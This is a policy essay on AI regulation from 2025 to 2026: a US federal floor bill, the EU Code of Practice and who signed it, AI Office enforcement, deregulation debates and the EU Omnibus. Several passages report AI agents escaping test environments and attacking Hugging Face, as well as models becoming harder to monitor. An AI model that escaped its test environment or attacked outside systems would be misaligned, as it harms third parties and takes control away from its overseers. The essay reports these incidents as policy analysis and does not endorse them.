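On 19 November Trahan released a new summary of the bill that turns Section 9 into a floor, so more protective state laws would stand. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state law with a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident would be stricter than the bill in one respect and laxer in the other.

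Democrats won both chambers in November, so Trahan's party will control the agenda from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a federal floor in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join. President Trump has sought to limit state AI laws and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate if everyone voted.

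Republicans and the industry therefore still have bargaining power, and a federal floor would give them little of what they wanted from preemption. Without an agreement, the state laws stay in force, and the New York and Illinois acts begin to take effect on 1 January 2027. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will take part in the negotiations as a member of the House.

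## How developers responded to the EU Code of Practice

No higher government can override the European Union's AI Act, whereas Congress can override the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, so it is a good test of trading up. If Vogel and Bradford are right, American and Chinese developers will comply to keep their European customers and then apply the same rules to the models they sell elsewhere. The Code of Practice of July 2025 provides some evidence, because each company had to decide publicly whether to sign it.

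### What the Act requires

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it planned to regulate AI by use, with strict rules for software that screened job applicants but not for spam filters. This left a gap for models that could be used in thousands of different products. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, and others raised the problem in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In December 2023 lawmakers agreed to close the gap by putting duties on the companies that provide the models.

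Every provider of a general-purpose model must do four things:

1. Keep technical documentation on the model.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the model's training content.

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence has only the last two duties, unless the model carries "systemic risk", a label that covers mainly models above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. The Commission expects these providers to address large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, as well as threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU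 begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have a transition period (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026), so a developer can have different duties for different models. The EU's Omnibus law later postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, but not these duties.

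### What the Code adds

The Act states the duties in general terms, and the Code describes how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, including model providers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter includes measures for respecting rights holders' refusals, preventing infringing outputs and handling complaints. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

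Under the safety chapter's eighth commitment, a developer must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance about it. It must give those people enough staff, money, computing power and information, and describe the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, the EU's version of a frontier AI framework. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published by the European Commission, treats the allocation as the part that most needs clarifying.

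Developers must comply with the AI Act but can choose whether to sign the Code. Signatories can show that they comply by following the Code, which the European Commission says involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods. The Commission also promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. *AI Act*, an explainer by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, reports that the Commission had announced stricter controls for companies that did not sign.

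In terms of the soap maker example, signing lowers the cost of complying in the strict market (c), but not the cost of extending the rule (e) or of keeping a separate version (F). A signature therefore shows that a company means to comply in Europe, but gives little evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

### Who signed

The table follows the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which listed 21 full signatories in September 2026.

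| Response | Developers | How they must show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and 15 others | By following the Code |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI | By following the Code on safety, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Refused | Meta | By other means |
| Not on the list | DeepSeek, Alibaba | By other means |

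The list of signatories has shrunk since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported about 26 in Euronews. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM remain on it. The safety chapter applies to only a small number of providers, so many of the smaller signatories took on no safety duties by signing.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions overreach. The copyright objection concerns a rule about training, which a developer cannot cheaply confine to Europe. That objection does not explain why Meta also rejected the safety chapter, even though it had already published its own safety framework.

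Although Meta refused to sign the Code, the Act still applies to any general-purpose model it offers in the EU, and Meta has to convince the Commission that it complies without relying on the Code. That is a small burden for a company with a large legal department. Meta had already shown it was willing to withhold individual models from Europe, and signing would not have prevented that.

The Chinese developers are in a different position because they publish the weights of many of their models. Publishing weights does not exempt a developer from the safety duties, but a company that gives its model away earns little from Europeans who run it on their own machines, so it has less to lose if the EU shuts it out. People can also still download the weights after a ban, as Italy's ban on the DeepSeek app showed. Bradford's theory assumes that a regulator can withhold something the firm wants,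 and this assumption is weak for open-weight models.

### OpenAI's frameworks before and after the Code

OpenAI had a global safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, before the Code existed. The framework dates from 2023, and the company updated it in 2025. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as explaining how its practices align with new legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

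OpenAI kept one global safety policy, rather than writing a separate one for Europe or simply rewriting the global one to European specifications, and published a legal document covering two jurisdictions. The document appeared almost ten months after the EU duties began and almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Neither its date nor its text shows which law prompted it.

Anthropic also kept its own safety policy separate from its legal compliance document. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and retained its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had written before any such law existed. The California deadline explains the framework's timing better than the European one does.

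Google DeepMind's change is stronger evidence of European influence. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the dangers that its Frontier Safety Framework tracks, two months after the Code named it as a risk that signatories must assess. The American state laws do not require this. But DeepMind had already studied manipulation for years, so the timing only suggests that the Code influenced the change.

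On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) announced that the company had "strengthened" its approach to safety, security, transparency and provenance "in line with the EU framework". Infobae's *Desde las marcas de agua hasta la ciberdefensa* (2026) summarises the measures it cited. Most of the safety measures were old: tests before release, published reports on major models, outside experts who probe for weaknesses, and the Preparedness Framework. By OpenAI's own account, European law changed how it labels its output more visibly than how it handles catastrophic risk. To show provenance, meaning that AI produced something, the company was extending hidden watermarks and attached metadata from images to audio, and planned to do the same for text.

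Signing the Code also does not seem to have stopped companies from weakening their promises. The Future of Life Institute found that four developers had backed away from promises to pause. All of them except Meta had signed the Code.

### Whether signing cost anything

Companies may have signed because the Code described what they were already doing. When OpenAI signed, it claimed in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it had always followed the Code's principles and that signing reinforced measures it already had. In *A primer on the EU AI Act*, it also credited its own safety work with informing a Code "based on industry best practices". OpenAI has an interest in appearing to have led its regulator, but independent researchers found something similar.

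*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's safety measures with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, and finds relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. This is good evidence that the drafters took much of the safety chapter from existing practice. But the paper covers what companies had written, and a sentence in a safety policy can describe anything from a full testing programme to an intention.

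If the rival explanation is right, the signatures are almost no evidence of the European market's pull, because developers would have behaved the same way if that market were a tenth of its size. The companies would have influenced Brussels rather than the reverse. Holzinger and Knill's point about cheap rules would also apply.

The explanation fits some parts of the Code better than others. The Commission's legal analysis compares the measures on responsibility with best practice in other safety-critical industries, which suggests that they were modelled on practice outside AI. The Code's coverage of threats to fundamental rights and most of its rules on outside evaluation also go beyond what the American laws require. The Code also turns existing practices into evidence of legal compliance. A company could drop a voluntary test without explaining itself to anyone, but a signatory that dropped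 the same test would have to show the Commission another way of meeting the Act. The Code may therefore matter most by keeping companies from abandoning safety practices, an effect that would be hard to see by comparing documents from before and after July 2025.

### Two answers to the same rule on watermarks

Developers' responses to Article 50, a separate part of the Act, are easier to compare. Since August 2026, the article has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that other software can detect it. Anthropic announced that month that it would put invisible watermarks in the text of all new Claude models worldwide. OpenAI announced a text watermark in early October and limited the default rollout to the EU, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*. Developers elsewhere can turn the watermark on for some of the OpenAI models they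 build on.

OpenAI's choice matches what the earlier calculation predicts for a deployment rule. The watermark slightly shifts the model's choice of words, so the company can turn it on for some accounts and leave it off for others, which makes F small. Extending it to customers outside Europe could cost more, because they might object to a mark that their own law does not require, and OpenAI warned that detectors sometimes find watermarks in text that has none and miss real ones.

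Anthropic had much the same technical options and extended the rule. It may have put more value on a reputation for openness, or found one system easier to run. The cost of a separate version does not alone determine whether a company extends a rule, because two companies with similar products can weigh e differently. When developers can cheaply confine a rule to Europe, its spread will depend on individual companies' preferences.

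### What a product-safety law can export

In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Almada and Radu applied Bradford's five conditions to the Act shortly before it became law. They judged that Europe's market was large enough and its officials expert enough. Providers could not avoid the Act by moving abroad, because it covers systems whose output reaches the EU.

The remaining conditions held only for parts of the Act. It was stricter than other countries' rules on banned uses, some aspects of high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk, but it required little more than disclosure for most other systems. Companies could still sell banned systems in countries that allowed them. General-purpose models were much harder to split by market, since only a few firms have the data and computing power to train them, and smaller companies build on those firms' models. Almada and Radu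 therefore expected a limited Brussels effect, concentrated in high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

They thought this limited success could do damage because of the EU's constitutional limits. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and they have not given it a general power to protect fundamental rights. The Act therefore rests on the EU's authority over the single market and uses the methods of product-safety law, which measures risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. That works for a battery that might catch fire, but less well for harms that accumulate. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects one applicant in a thousand, each employer may judge the risk small. But if every employer in a city uses the tool, it may reject the same applicant for every job.

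The Act also leaves companies to turn abstract requirements into software, with help from technical standards that private bodies write with little public involvement. Customers abroad may take compliance with European rules as proof that a system respects people's rights. Legislatures without much technical expertise may copy the Act along with its gaps. Almada and Radu noted that the EU was pressing the Council of Europe, a larger human rights organisation, to align its AI convention more closely with the Act, a change that could have removed an alternative to it.

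This criticism applies less to the Code's safety chapter, because a cyberattack or a biological attack is the kind of discrete event that product-safety law can handle, even if nobody can estimate its likelihood well. The form of the law creates a different limit for frontier AI, because it constrains developers least before release, when the incidents of summer 2026 happened.

### Enforcement since August 2026

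Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and refusing a request for information can itself bring a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A company that made 2% of its sales in Europe could in principle be fined more than its annual European revenue.

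The office first used these powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had published no summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission has not published their names, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

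This is the only visible sign of how the Commission treats companies outside the Code, and it falls short of the stricter control that UGGC Avocats described. The Commission chose companies for the second set of requests because of missing summaries and silence, not because they had refused to sign. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concludes that the office expects companies either to have signed or to meet the three chapters' requirements another way. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or sales restriction against a non-signatory under these rules.

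OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but leaves some doubt about how serious an incident has to be.

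On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told reporters that her officials had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office asked how many incidents occurred, which of them affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

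Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and legal experts doubt that it covers these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, saying that the rules don't apply during a test but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. On this view, the EU could punish an escape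 but would have little power over a laboratory whose weak controls had not yet failed.

The EU's regulatory capacity, another of Bradford's conditions, is also still developing. The AI Office has hired 38 more people and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission's reliance on press reports supports their complaint.

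### What would count as a Brussels effect

The Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike, so comparing the two groups can show the effect of signing the Code but not the effect of the Act. A better comparison would be with frontier developers that sell nothing in Europe, but hardly any exist. Evidence of the Act's effect will have to come from changes that the Act required and that no other law or earlier practice explains.

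| Where to look | For a Brussels effect | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | A developer adds something that only the EU requires and applies it to its models everywhere | It had the practice already, or confines the change to Europe |
| Testing | A worldwide launch waits for an evaluation that only the EU requires | The launch goes ahead elsewhere and Europe waits |
| Watermarks | OpenAI makes its EU default worldwide | Anthropic limits its watermark to Europe |
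| Companies outside the Code | Meta or DeepSeek changes a model to satisfy the Commission and sells that version everywhere | They withhold models from Europe, or ignore the rules and keep their European users |
| Other governments | Developers that already comply ask their home governments for the same rules | Governments adopt similar rules only through international negotiation |

The last row distinguishes harmonisation from market pressure. Virkkunen is seeking common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and an agreement in one of those forums could spread European standards even if no exporter had asked for them. The unenacted Illinois bill that refers to the Code's safety requirements is a small example of direct borrowing.

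If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, the cases could produce stronger evidence than any of the documents so far. A developer can switch off a watermark outside Europe, but it tests a new model before deciding where to sell it, so an order to secure its test environments would protect people everywhere. If the companies persuade a court that the Act does not cover work inside the laboratory, European law will have little control over the stage of development at which the summer's attacks occurred.

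## Whether governments have been competing to deregulate AI since 2025

The EU was dropping or delaying other AI rules while it prepared to enforce its duties on general-purpose models. The United States and Britain also changed course in early 2025. Critics saw a race to the bottom, but governments can deregulate at the same time without competing. Under Carruthers and Lamoreaux's two conditions, they are competing only if firms move because of rules and governments write rules with those moves in mind.

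### The turn in Washington, London and Brussels

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. President Biden's 2023 order had, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the federal government. Trump revoked it along with a long list of Biden's other orders, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

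Three days later Trump signed the replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. In his December order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

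Britain made three smaller changes. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 countries supported. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. Ministers postponed a promised bill on the most powerful models. On 14 February, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute.

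According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute's new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech but would gain a team on criminal misuse. Kyle said its work "won't change". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the institute's original mandate.

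The European Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The 2022 proposal would have helped people sue over harm caused by AI. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring tool, for example, would struggle to prove what went wrong inside the software. The directive would have let a court order the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the company had broken certain duties in the AI Act, the court could also have presumed that this caused the harm, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

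In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. Most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were late, as were the national authorities and testing bodies. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) warned that these delays would raise compliance costs and slow innovation. The Commission estimated that the changes would save about €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. It published no impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical.

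### What each government said, and what firms had done

The table shows whether each change meets the two conditions. It also separates attracting new firms from helping those already present, because only the first is competition for mobile firms in the strict sense.

| Change | Reason given | Companies moving or threatening to | Aimed at attracting firms | Answer to another government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
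| US revocation and new order | American dominance in AI, and AI free of ideological bias | The order cites none | It mainly helps developers already in the country | It reverses Biden's policy and names no foreign rival |
| UK institute renamed | A clearer focus on security and crime | The announcement cites none | Partly, since Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day | It came three days after the Paris summit, but Kyle gave no such reason |
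| UK bill postponed | Alignment with the Trump administration, by press accounts | No particular company cited | Yes, by the same accounts | Yes, by the same accounts |
| EU liability proposal withdrawn | No agreement in sight; later, competitiveness | The Commission cited none | Only indirectly, through less red tape | Disputed |
| EU Omnibus | Late standards, compliance costs and competitiveness | The proposal cites none | It mainly helps companies already selling in the EU | The proposal names no other government |

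The British bill comes closest to regulatory competition. The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers had held it back to stay in line with Washington, because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. If that is right, the government was responding both to another government's policy and to the risk that firms would go elsewhere. The report relied on unnamed Labour sources, though, and named no company that had threatened to leave.

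The renaming of the institute is weaker evidence. Kyle said the Anthropic agreement would be used to explore the use of AI in public services, and that Britain wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. A government that wants such partners has a reason to sound welcoming. But the institute had no power to impose duties on developers before the change, so renaming it did not relax any rule.

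The American orders fit the theory of regulatory competition poorly. Most leading developers were already in the country, and Biden's reporting duty placed little burden on companies that tested their models anyway. Washington wanted American companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, a goal that does not require any company to move.

Meta and Apple had held back products in Europe mainly because of data protection and competition law, which the Omnibus on AI does not amend. The AI Act applies to companies selling in the EU wherever they are based, so relaxing it gives them no reason to move their laboratories there.

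The Commission may still have hoped that the Omnibus would attract more investment. Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, reports that private AI investment in 2023 was about $67 billion in the United States and $8 billion in Europe. Even the Commission's higher estimate of the Omnibus savings is less than 1% of that $59 billion gap. Savings on paperwork are not directly comparable to investment, but with savings this small, the Omnibus alone seems unlikely to persuade many investors to move.

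### Domestic politics, trade pressure and imitation

The liability proposal faced opposition before Trump returned to office. The Commission still backed it in July 2024, when it sent lawmakers an updated text, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. But member states doubted that they needed it. Nannini reports that by October 2024 France was arguing that the proposal did "not seem justified" and might do more harm than good. Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations, and several countries objected that their courts had no comparable procedure for ordering evidence. In September 2024, in his report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi had blamed the EU's many technology laws for holding back innovation.

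The timing of the withdrawal nevertheless looked suspicious. On 11 February, the day the Commission adopted the work programme that listed the proposal for withdrawal, US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at the Paris summit. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, reported that the Commission had added the proposal to the list following such criticism. Two facts suggest that the decision was made late. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, publicly defended the directive on 11 February, and three weeks earlier Parliament's lead negotiator, Axel Voss, had published a timetable running into 2026.

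Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, denied acting under American pressure and told the Financial Times that the EU wanted to become more competitive by cutting bureaucracy (Gülen 2025, *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence*). The work programme gave another reason for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). Virkkunen had pushed strongly for withdrawal, according to Bertuzzi (2025, *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*). The two explanations are compatible, because she would have found it easier to give up a proposal that national governments disliked.

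Scholars disagree about how much the United States influenced the withdrawal. Nannini doubts the official denials because the EU moved so quickly toward American preferences. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allows that Washington may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, call the withdrawal a sign of "dissensus, not consensus", meaning that the Commission could not gather enough support to continue. The October objections support the last two accounts. American pressure may explain why the proposal was withdrawn in February, but it does not explain why so few defended it.

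Even where American pressure led governments to loosen AI rules, they would not be competing to attract firms. Trump was threatening tariffs, and Vance complained in Paris of "onerous international rules" on American companies. A government that gives in to a tariff threat is protecting its exporters, and it might do the same even if AI companies could not relocate.

Lobbying by European business explains the contents of the Omnibus better than American pressure does. The EU kept the rules for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies, and delayed the rules on high-risk uses, which affect European manufacturers, employers and banks, as well as their foreign suppliers. Mügge and Saari had already suggested in February 2025 that looser rules might be meant for European firms, as part of an industrial policy to reduce dependence on American technology.

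There is some evidence of imitation, mostly in names and slogans. In June 2025 the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the texts of Trump's order and the Omnibus have little in common, unlike California's and New York's laws. The order consists mostly of instructions to agencies, while the Omnibus amends dozens of articles in a statute that stays in force.

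### The argument that strict rules push development abroad

Companies have made this argument in two forms. The first is that developers will leave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI's laboratory was in San Francisco, so leaving would have meant withholding a product from the EU. In 2025 Anthropic warned the US government that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", but it was asking for more electricity, not weaker safety rules.

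The second form is more common and does not depend on anyone relocating. It is the claim that if American rules slow American developers, Chinese ones will overtake them. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American leadership. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

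There is a serious safety argument for this, as in the earlier example of two states. If a careless foreign developer would build a dangerous model anyway, slowing down a careful domestic developer might protect nobody.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the argument on national security grounds. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that extra speed adds more to a country's security than oversight could by preventing harm. He argues that this belief assumes that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down significantly, and that a faster, less regulated industry makes the country safer overall.

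His objections can be put as a calculation. Dropping a safety rule pays if

m × v > h

where m is the number of months by which it lengthens the country's lead, v is the security value of each month, and h is the extra expected harm to the country.

Suppose a rule delays developers by two months, each month of lead is worth 10, and dropping the rule adds 15 in expected harm. The gain of 20 exceeds the harm, so the government deregulates. That decision is wrong if rivals copy the new capability within a month, which cuts the gain to 10, or if the rule delayed developers by only half a month, which makes the gain 5. If looser security makes it easier for an enemy to steal the model, the harm might rise to 25, which exceeds even the full gain of 20.

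If the rival government reasons the same way, both countries drop their rules and neither gains a lead. Each then expects 30 in extra harm, provided that harm from either country's models reaches both. This is Radaelli's prisoner's dilemma, except that the countries compete for a technological lead instead of mobile capital. Abiri calls this mutually assured deregulation.

His evidence for the three objections varies in strength. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That gap is in scores, and a small difference in score might still represent several months of work. Supporters of the race could also answer that a short lead might be decisive if AI systems begin to speed up their own development.

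Abiri points to research suggesting that well-designed rules can encourage innovation, but he acknowledges that much of it concerns environmental regulation. California provides more direct evidence. It passed SB 53 in 2025 and still drew most American venture capital for AI in 2026. But SB 53 requires little, so the figures do not show how an expensive rule would affect investment.

The third objection is his strongest. He argues that deregulation would expose a country to cyberattacks and machine-made propaganda in the near term, to wider access to biological weapons later, and eventually to systems that nobody can control. Since he wrote, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face during a test, which shows that an AI developer can damage its own country's companies without help from a rival. But this objection supports only those AI rules that reduce such risks.

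Abiri finds similar thinking in Beijing. In July 2023 China dropped a broad licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept its content controls and security assessments. He concedes that the evidence about Chinese motives is mostly circumstantial. The order of events also does not fit a race to deregulate. Biden issued an order tightening American rules three months after China eased its draft, and Trump revoked that order after winning the next election.

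### What moved the other way in 2026

Lawmakers made the Omnibus stricter in several ways before it became law. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

The final law delays the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed, although the Commission had wanted them to depend on when technical standards were ready.

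The Commission also wanted to end companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and to have governments encourage staff training instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still requires companies to take measures to support that understanding, but they no longer have to ensure a particular level of knowledge. This weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025, so an independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is slightly too generous in stating that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

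Lawmakers also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits AI systems made to generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably generate such material because their makers did not install reasonable safeguards. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into X, under a different law, over sexualised images produced by its Grok tool. The ban suggests that public anger about a visible harm can lead lawmakers to add a prohibition even to a law meant to reduce regulation.

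The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more work and power. According to The Brussels Times, it now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms. The Commission had estimated that its own version would require 53 full-time staff, 38 of them new. The office can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues, according to the independent guide. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be up to about €2.7 million a day. At that rate, the total would exceed the Act's maximum fine for such a company, €600 million, after about seven months.

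The Trump administration also moved toward oversight. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the accord has no legal force, while the same companies can be fined in Europe. A signatory that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The accord is therefore weak regulation, but a government trying to attract developers through lax rules would have had little reason to ask for it.

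The EU renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels had failed to win Trump over and hoped his weaker position would make agreement easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and campaign groups have asked the EU to support it.

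A pact would remove the incentive to deregulate in Abiri's dilemma, because a government could keep its safety rules without fearing that a rival had dropped its own. It would work only if members could not cheat, and preventing cheating would require inspectors inside laboratories. The EU, like Vogel's exporters, would also gain if its competitors had to adopt a standard it already applies.

### What changed for frontier safety

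Rules on frontier safety have been weakened less than AI regulation in general. The EU delayed its rules on hiring tools and medical devices, but it kept its duties on models with systemic risk and began enforcing them on schedule.

The largest loss of oversight was in the United States. Biden's executive order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety information with the federal government, and Trump revoked that requirement before any state law had replaced it. California's SB 53 restored part of this reporting in January 2026, but developers report to state officials. Federal officials now receive the information only if developers agree to share it.

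Britain had no frontier rule to remove, but it gave up the prospect of a law that would have bound the developers of frontier models. The institute continued to test those models. Ten days after the renaming, the government told Parliament that it had to take seriously the possibility of risks from "the models themselves", in a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

The failed European directive was also only a proposal. A study for the European Parliament had recommended extending it to general-purpose models, but the Commission's text would have let courts order disclosure only for high-risk systems. If lawmakers had accepted the recommendation, victims' lawyers might have obtained documents from inside AI developers, where regulators see very little.

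In January 2025 Biden's order was the main binding safety rule for frontier developers in the three jurisdictions. By December 2026 these developers had enforceable duties in the EU and California, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect within weeks. Governments meanwhile delayed or abandoned broader rules that would have affected thousands of ordinary businesses. If they had been competing to attract frontier developers, they would have weakened the frontier rules first.

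## The Delaware debate and the choice of corporate law by AI developers

American states openly compete for companies to incorporate there, and a company can change its state of incorporation without moving its business. By contrast, none of the governments that loosened AI rules in 2025 clearly did so to attract frontier developers.

### Choosing a state without moving there

To create a corporation, the founders file a short document called a charter, or certificate of incorporation, with a state office. They name an agent there to receive legal papers and pay the state an annual tax. To move the charter to another state later, the directors propose the move, the shareholders vote on it and the company files new papers. ExxonMobil has had its charter in New Jersey since 1882 and its headquarters in Texas since 1989. In May 2026 its shareholders voted to move the charter to Texas (Duke,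 2026, *ExxonMobil shareholders approve moving company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas*).

A company's state of incorporation matters because, under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply that state's law to relations among the company's directors, officers and shareholders. That law determines, for example, whether shareholders can sue directors who approved a bad merger. The doctrine spares companies from conflicting rules on questions such as who may vote for the board. It does not cover a company's dealings with outsiders, so a company that poisons a river in Ohio is liable under Ohio and federal law wherever it is incorporated.

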